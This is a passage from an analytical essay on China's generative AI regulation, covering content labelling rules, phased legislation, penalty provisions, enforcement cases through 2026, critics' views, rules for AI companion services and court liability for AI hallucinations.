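- A visible label (显式标识) is one that people can notice, such as a line of text, a symbol on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. A chatbot's provider can put it in the text or show it on the screen around the conversation.
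- A hidden label (隐式标识) is data inside the file. It records that AI made the content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. The rules encourage digital watermarks but do not require them.

The AI service provider must add a visible label where the deep synthesis rules require a conspicuous one, and a hidden label in the metadata of the files it generates. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply one only after the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

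Companies that don't generate AI content themselves also have labelling duties. A platform where people post content has to check the metadata of uploaded files. If it finds a hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and check their labelling materials. Users have to declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label.

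For the bank, this mostly means a notice in the chat window and metadata in any downloadable document or image. Like other providers, it must also supply its labelling materials during algorithm filing and security assessment. The system is weakest after content leaves the app. Metadata can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or converts a file, and the platform then has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detection software. Unlabelled material was still circulating months after the rules took effect. The February 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists a crackdown by the internet regulators on false information that carried no AI label.

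## Zhu's judgement of the rules' scope and enforceability

Filing, testing and labelling achieve little unless the regulator acts against companies that skip them. The joint paper doesn't discuss penalties under the Measures, and neither does Xinhua's account of the *Science* article. Their general arguments about Chinese AI regulation still imply a view of the Measures, and that view can now be tested against three years of enforcement and later rules.

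### Legislating in phases

Zhu and his co-authors suggest three strategies for China to reach a general AI law in steps. Courts and agencies would adapt existing law through interpretation and guidance. Regional governments would run pilots under delegated powers, and the results would inform national standards. Legislators would pass small, targeted rules for urgent problems while they work on the general law.

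A footnote credits this plan to a July 2024 press article whose headline calls for "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) phased legislation. The Cyberspace Administration of China had already adopted the same principle a year earlier, in Article 3 of the Measures. AGORA's English text translates it there as "tolerant and cautious" management.

The paper's main example of success is self-driving cars. Beijing issued rules for road tests in December 2017, Shanghai followed two months later, and three national ministries issued testing rules in April 2018. Shenzhen passed the first comprehensive local law on such cars in 2022, and a national pilot for market access began in November 2023. By August 2024 the authorities had issued over 16,000 test permits and opened more than 32,000 kilometres of public road to testing. Zhu and his co-authors give no accident figures, so readers cannot tell from these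 numbers how safe the pilots were.

Their financial example, robo-advisers, fared worse. These programs, which choose investments for customers, appeared in China in 2014 under lax rules. Many failed after 2016, and regulators eventually shut down nearly all those run by independent companies. The authors blame limited oversight in the early years.

The Measures only partly fit this programme. They are a targeted rule for an urgent problem, but the CAC applied them nationwide without a regional trial.

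The paper compares China with the EU mostly on technical standards, where it finds far more similarity than difference. Both systems draw on international standards and set strict requirements for training data. According to the paper, the main difference is that China has bigger digital platforms and more industrial demand for AI. It gives figures for China's digital economy and computing power but no matching figures for the EU, so the size of the gap is unclear.

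Their point about timing is more useful for understanding the Measures. International standards usually take 24 to 36 months to approve, and few exist for generative AI, so technical guidance fills the gap. China used its February 2024 security document in this way.

### Openness and staged market entry

The *Science* article is more favourable. According to Xinhua, it concludes that China's six-pillar system has been notably effective at encouraging open-source innovation while controlling safety risks. The system exempts open-source releases and academic use from filing. Its third pillar is the internet courts, which handle disputes over new technologies, and its sixth lets companies move products gradually from closed testing to real-world use. The researchers also describe tighter controls that China is exploring, such as mandatory ethical review for some high-risk AI work.

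The clearest judgement on scope in either text is that the rules exempt open-source models. A developer can post a model on GitHub or Hugging Face without filing anything, and the CAC's checks begin only when someone uses it to offer a public service. This spares researchers a lot of paperwork, but anyone who downloads the model can also run it privately, without the keyword lists and output filters that a filed service needs.

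The researchers defend openness for the sake of safety as well as innovation. They argue that fast-moving frontier AI urgently needs national institutions and international governance to enforce standards against recklessness and misuse. Those institutions depend on close global cooperation, and the researchers write that openness "has always and will always be necessary" for such cooperation.

This is a good argument for sharing research and safety methods across borders. It is a weaker argument for releasing any model without a filing, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Someone could accept the argument and still want the most capable models reviewed before they go online.

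Staged entry also fits driverless cars better than it fits chatbots. A company can test a chatbot on its own staff without filing, since the Measures exempt internal use. But the Measures have no middle stage in which the company could offer the chatbot to a limited number of the public under lighter rules.

Xinhua attributes to Zhu alone the opinion that China's framework can offer "a ready-made blueprint" for global AI governance. The joint paper, nine months earlier, was more reserved, warning that China still had trouble fitting its sectoral rules together with its broader governance of AI.

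### Penalties on paper

Article 20 of the April draft required regulators to punish violations under existing laws where possible. Where those laws had no penalty, the regulator could issue a warning and order corrections. If the provider refused or the case was serious, the regulator could suspend or terminate the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000 at the time). In *China's New AI Regulations*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang (2023) thought the fines were not harsh but saw criminal investigation as a real possibility.

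In the final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China removed both the fine and the power to terminate a service. Article 21 still refers first to existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

Fines returned in April 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services. These cover chatbots that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, sets out their penalties, which resemble those of the April draft:

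| | April draft, Art. 20 | Final Measures, Art. 21 | Human-like AI measures, Art. 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Warning, order to correct | Warning, public criticism, order to correct | Warning, order to correct |
| Serious or uncorrected cases | Suspension or termination | Suspension | Suspension |
| Fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; up to 200,000 if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm |

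The missing fine in Article 21 matters less than it appears to from the table. If a chatbot leaks its users' data, the regulator can impose fines under the data protection laws. The gap affects duties that exist only in the Measures, such as checking the quality of data annotation. Even for these duties, a suspension would cost the provider of a popular chatbot far more than 100,000 yuan.

### Enforcement cases

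The first cases were small. Feng reported in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that the CAC and local authorities punished several website operators in the first half of 2024. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) describes a December 2025 case in which a site's chatbot had produced prohibited material. The Chongqing regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Measures, ordered the operator to fix the problems by a deadline, and formally warned the staff responsible. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports penalties for four more providers in the city under the same rules.

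Campaigns have reached many more targets. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) describes a drive that led to the removal of more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents in under two months. Unregistered AI services were only one of the six categories it covered, alongside abuses such as tools that "undress" people in photos, so the totals are weak evidence about compliance with the Measures.

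According to Legal 500, the CAC began a national campaign in April 2026 against failures to file, weak security review, poor control of training data and missing labels. That month it also penalised three ByteDance apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for missing labels. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists the Measures among the rules the regulator cited. The CAC announced the campaign's first results on 6 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek among the companies involved, which shows that enforcement was no longer limited to obscure websites.

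The best evidence on penalties is a list of ten typical cases that the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 15 September 2026. Two involved generative AI:

- A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several other companies' models. It had not carried out a security assessment. Citing the Measures and the 2018 assessment rules, the local regulator issued a warning, ordered corrections and required strict treatment of the people responsible.
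- A company in Sichuan offered AI chat and image generation through a WeChat mini-program, without labels or a proper security assessment. The regulator ordered the program offline under the deep synthesis, labelling and assessment rules.

Neither company paid a fine. Six of the other eight cases ended in fines, for problems such as hacked websites, stolen data and unlawful collection of face scans. In all six, the regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law or the Personal Information Protection Law. The sample is small and the CAC selected the ten cases itself, but they fit the design of Article 21. A company that breaks one of the older laws risks a fine, while one that only skips its AI paperwork is more likely to get a warning or lose the product.

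### The doubts of April 2023

Three days after the CAC published its draft, Irene Zhang reported that many Chinese lawyers doubted the authorities could enforce it effectively as written. Her article's subtitle is the quotation "Let's just treat it as a beautiful vision for humanity." The article presents the reactions of four leading lawyers, but their names are behind the newsletter's paywall, so there is no basis for attributing these doubts to Zhu.

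Irene Zhang's own reasons were practical. Checking all training data for truth was a familiar problem, but she also pointed to Chinese censorship's reliance on slow manual work. The system had struggled with the flood of protest videos in November 2022 and was not ready for the endless text and images that AI can produce.

Zhu's texts contain no direct reply, though the joint paper's emphasis on the Algorithm Registry comes closest. A regulator can't read every answer a chatbot gives, but it can check whether the chatbot has a filing number. Most of the AI cases with published details concern similar procedural failures, such as a missing assessment or label, and only the December 2025 Chongqing case was decided on what the chatbot had written. The lawyers were therefore largely right about the draft's demand for truth, which the CAC dropped, but the CAC has shown that it can enforce its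 rules on market entry.

### Too heavy or too light

Critics of the final text disagree about whether it is too strict. Qi argued in late 2023 that filing and security assessment would overburden providers, especially small ones. Staff would have to prepare documents just after launch, when they should be fixing bugs. Companies that outsourced data annotation would have to spend more on training, testing and certifying annotators. Qi also thought content controls and restricted access could drive users to foreign services and reduce domestic providers' revenue.

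The best reply in Zhu's texts is the exemption for research and open-source releases, but it doesn't help a start-up whose business is a public chatbot. In the joint paper, Zhu and his co-authors also describe a scholars' draft law that would replace approval before launch with a notification system for "critical AI". They note that this would reduce the burden on new products, but they don't endorse the draft.

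Qi's fear of a general stall has not come true. The CAC's list of filed services has kept growing, and Roeingh puts the monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao at about 345 million. The worry about small companies is harder to dismiss, because a list of successful filings doesn't include the start-ups that gave up.

Angela Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. She argues that the Measures give the Chinese public little protection, since they mostly repeat existing law and leave hard questions, such as what counts as copyright infringement in training, to later decisions. In her view, their main function is to send a signal to investors, who were nervous after the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022. The softening of the final text showed them that the officials who favoured AI development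 had won the argument.

She also doubts that the state wants to be strict, because it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys from them. Leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, but she warns that the rules could fall behind the technology until accidents or even disasters follow.

The joint paper partly concedes this point. It describes a case of regulatory lag in which weak early rules on robo-advisers harmed customers and then the industry. Its answer is quick, targeted legislation for urgent problems, and AI companions have since provided a test of that strategy.

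The draft's duty to prevent overreliance covered all users, but the final Measures limited it to minors. By 2025 the Chinese market for AI companions was worth roughly 50 billion yuan, according to Roeingh, who also cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% showed signs of dependence on AI. The 2026 measures again cover adults. They ban services from inducing emotional reliance and require a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

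The CAC therefore took three years to return to a concern it had raised in its draft. The episode supports Angela Zhang's warning about lag, though the harm so far has been dependence rather than disaster. It also supports what Zhu and his co-authors say about the speed of targeted rules once the regulator decides to act. Tencent closed its companion service on 30 June 2026, two weeks before the measures took effect, and Alibaba closed its own on the day they did. Doubao gave users three months to move their data.

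The Chinese companies probably did this more to stay on good terms with the regulator that clears their other products than out of fear of fines. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about €26,000), whereas Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025. Enforcement looks weaker within the services that remain. Roeingh notes that Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that it "may" require age verification, and that minors can get around identity checks with someone else's ID.

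The new rules are also closer than the 2023 Measures to the staged entry that the *Science* article favours. A companion service needs a security assessment at launch and another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

### The courts and the missing AI law

The Measures let users report violations to the authorities but have no clause on compensation. Courts have had to decide compensation under general law, in line with the joint paper's first strategy. In China's first case on AI hallucination, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service, not a product, and held that a provider is liable only if it is at fault. According to Legal 500, the court also expected providers to take reasonable steps to improve accuracy, correct errors and tell users about the system's limits. This is close to the duty of "effective measures" in Article 4.

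The Supreme People's Court took the same position in its 2026 guidelines on AI disputes. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told China Daily (*Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use*, 2026) that there is no liability without fault, which should keep legal risk from discouraging innovation. The guidelines also clarify when a court can order someone to stop using a person's face or voice in an AI product before a lawsuit ends, and they require that the order go no further than necessary.

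An ordinary fault rule fits the *Science* article's confidence in the courts, but it favours providers, because the injured person has to show what went wrong inside a system that only the provider can inspect. The scholars' draft law that Zhu and his co-authors describe would instead presume fault for critical AI, so a developer would have to prove that it had acted properly.

China still has no general AI law. The State Council's plans for both 2023 and 2024 included one, which Zhu and his co-authors took as a sign of a deliberate, phased approach. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, but it contains no detailed duties for companies. In May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation, though Legal 500 notes that no official draft is public.

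Other Chinese scholars share the view, set out in a paper Zhu co-wrote, that China should regulate AI in phases. Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, also defends small, fast rules as a step towards a fuller law. Experience since 2023 mostly supports them, because the CAC has dealt with AI labels and AI companions much faster than the legislature has dealt with AI in general. But the joint paper sets no test for when legislators have learned enough from the pilots and targeted rules to write the general law, so its supporters can explain any delay as another phase.
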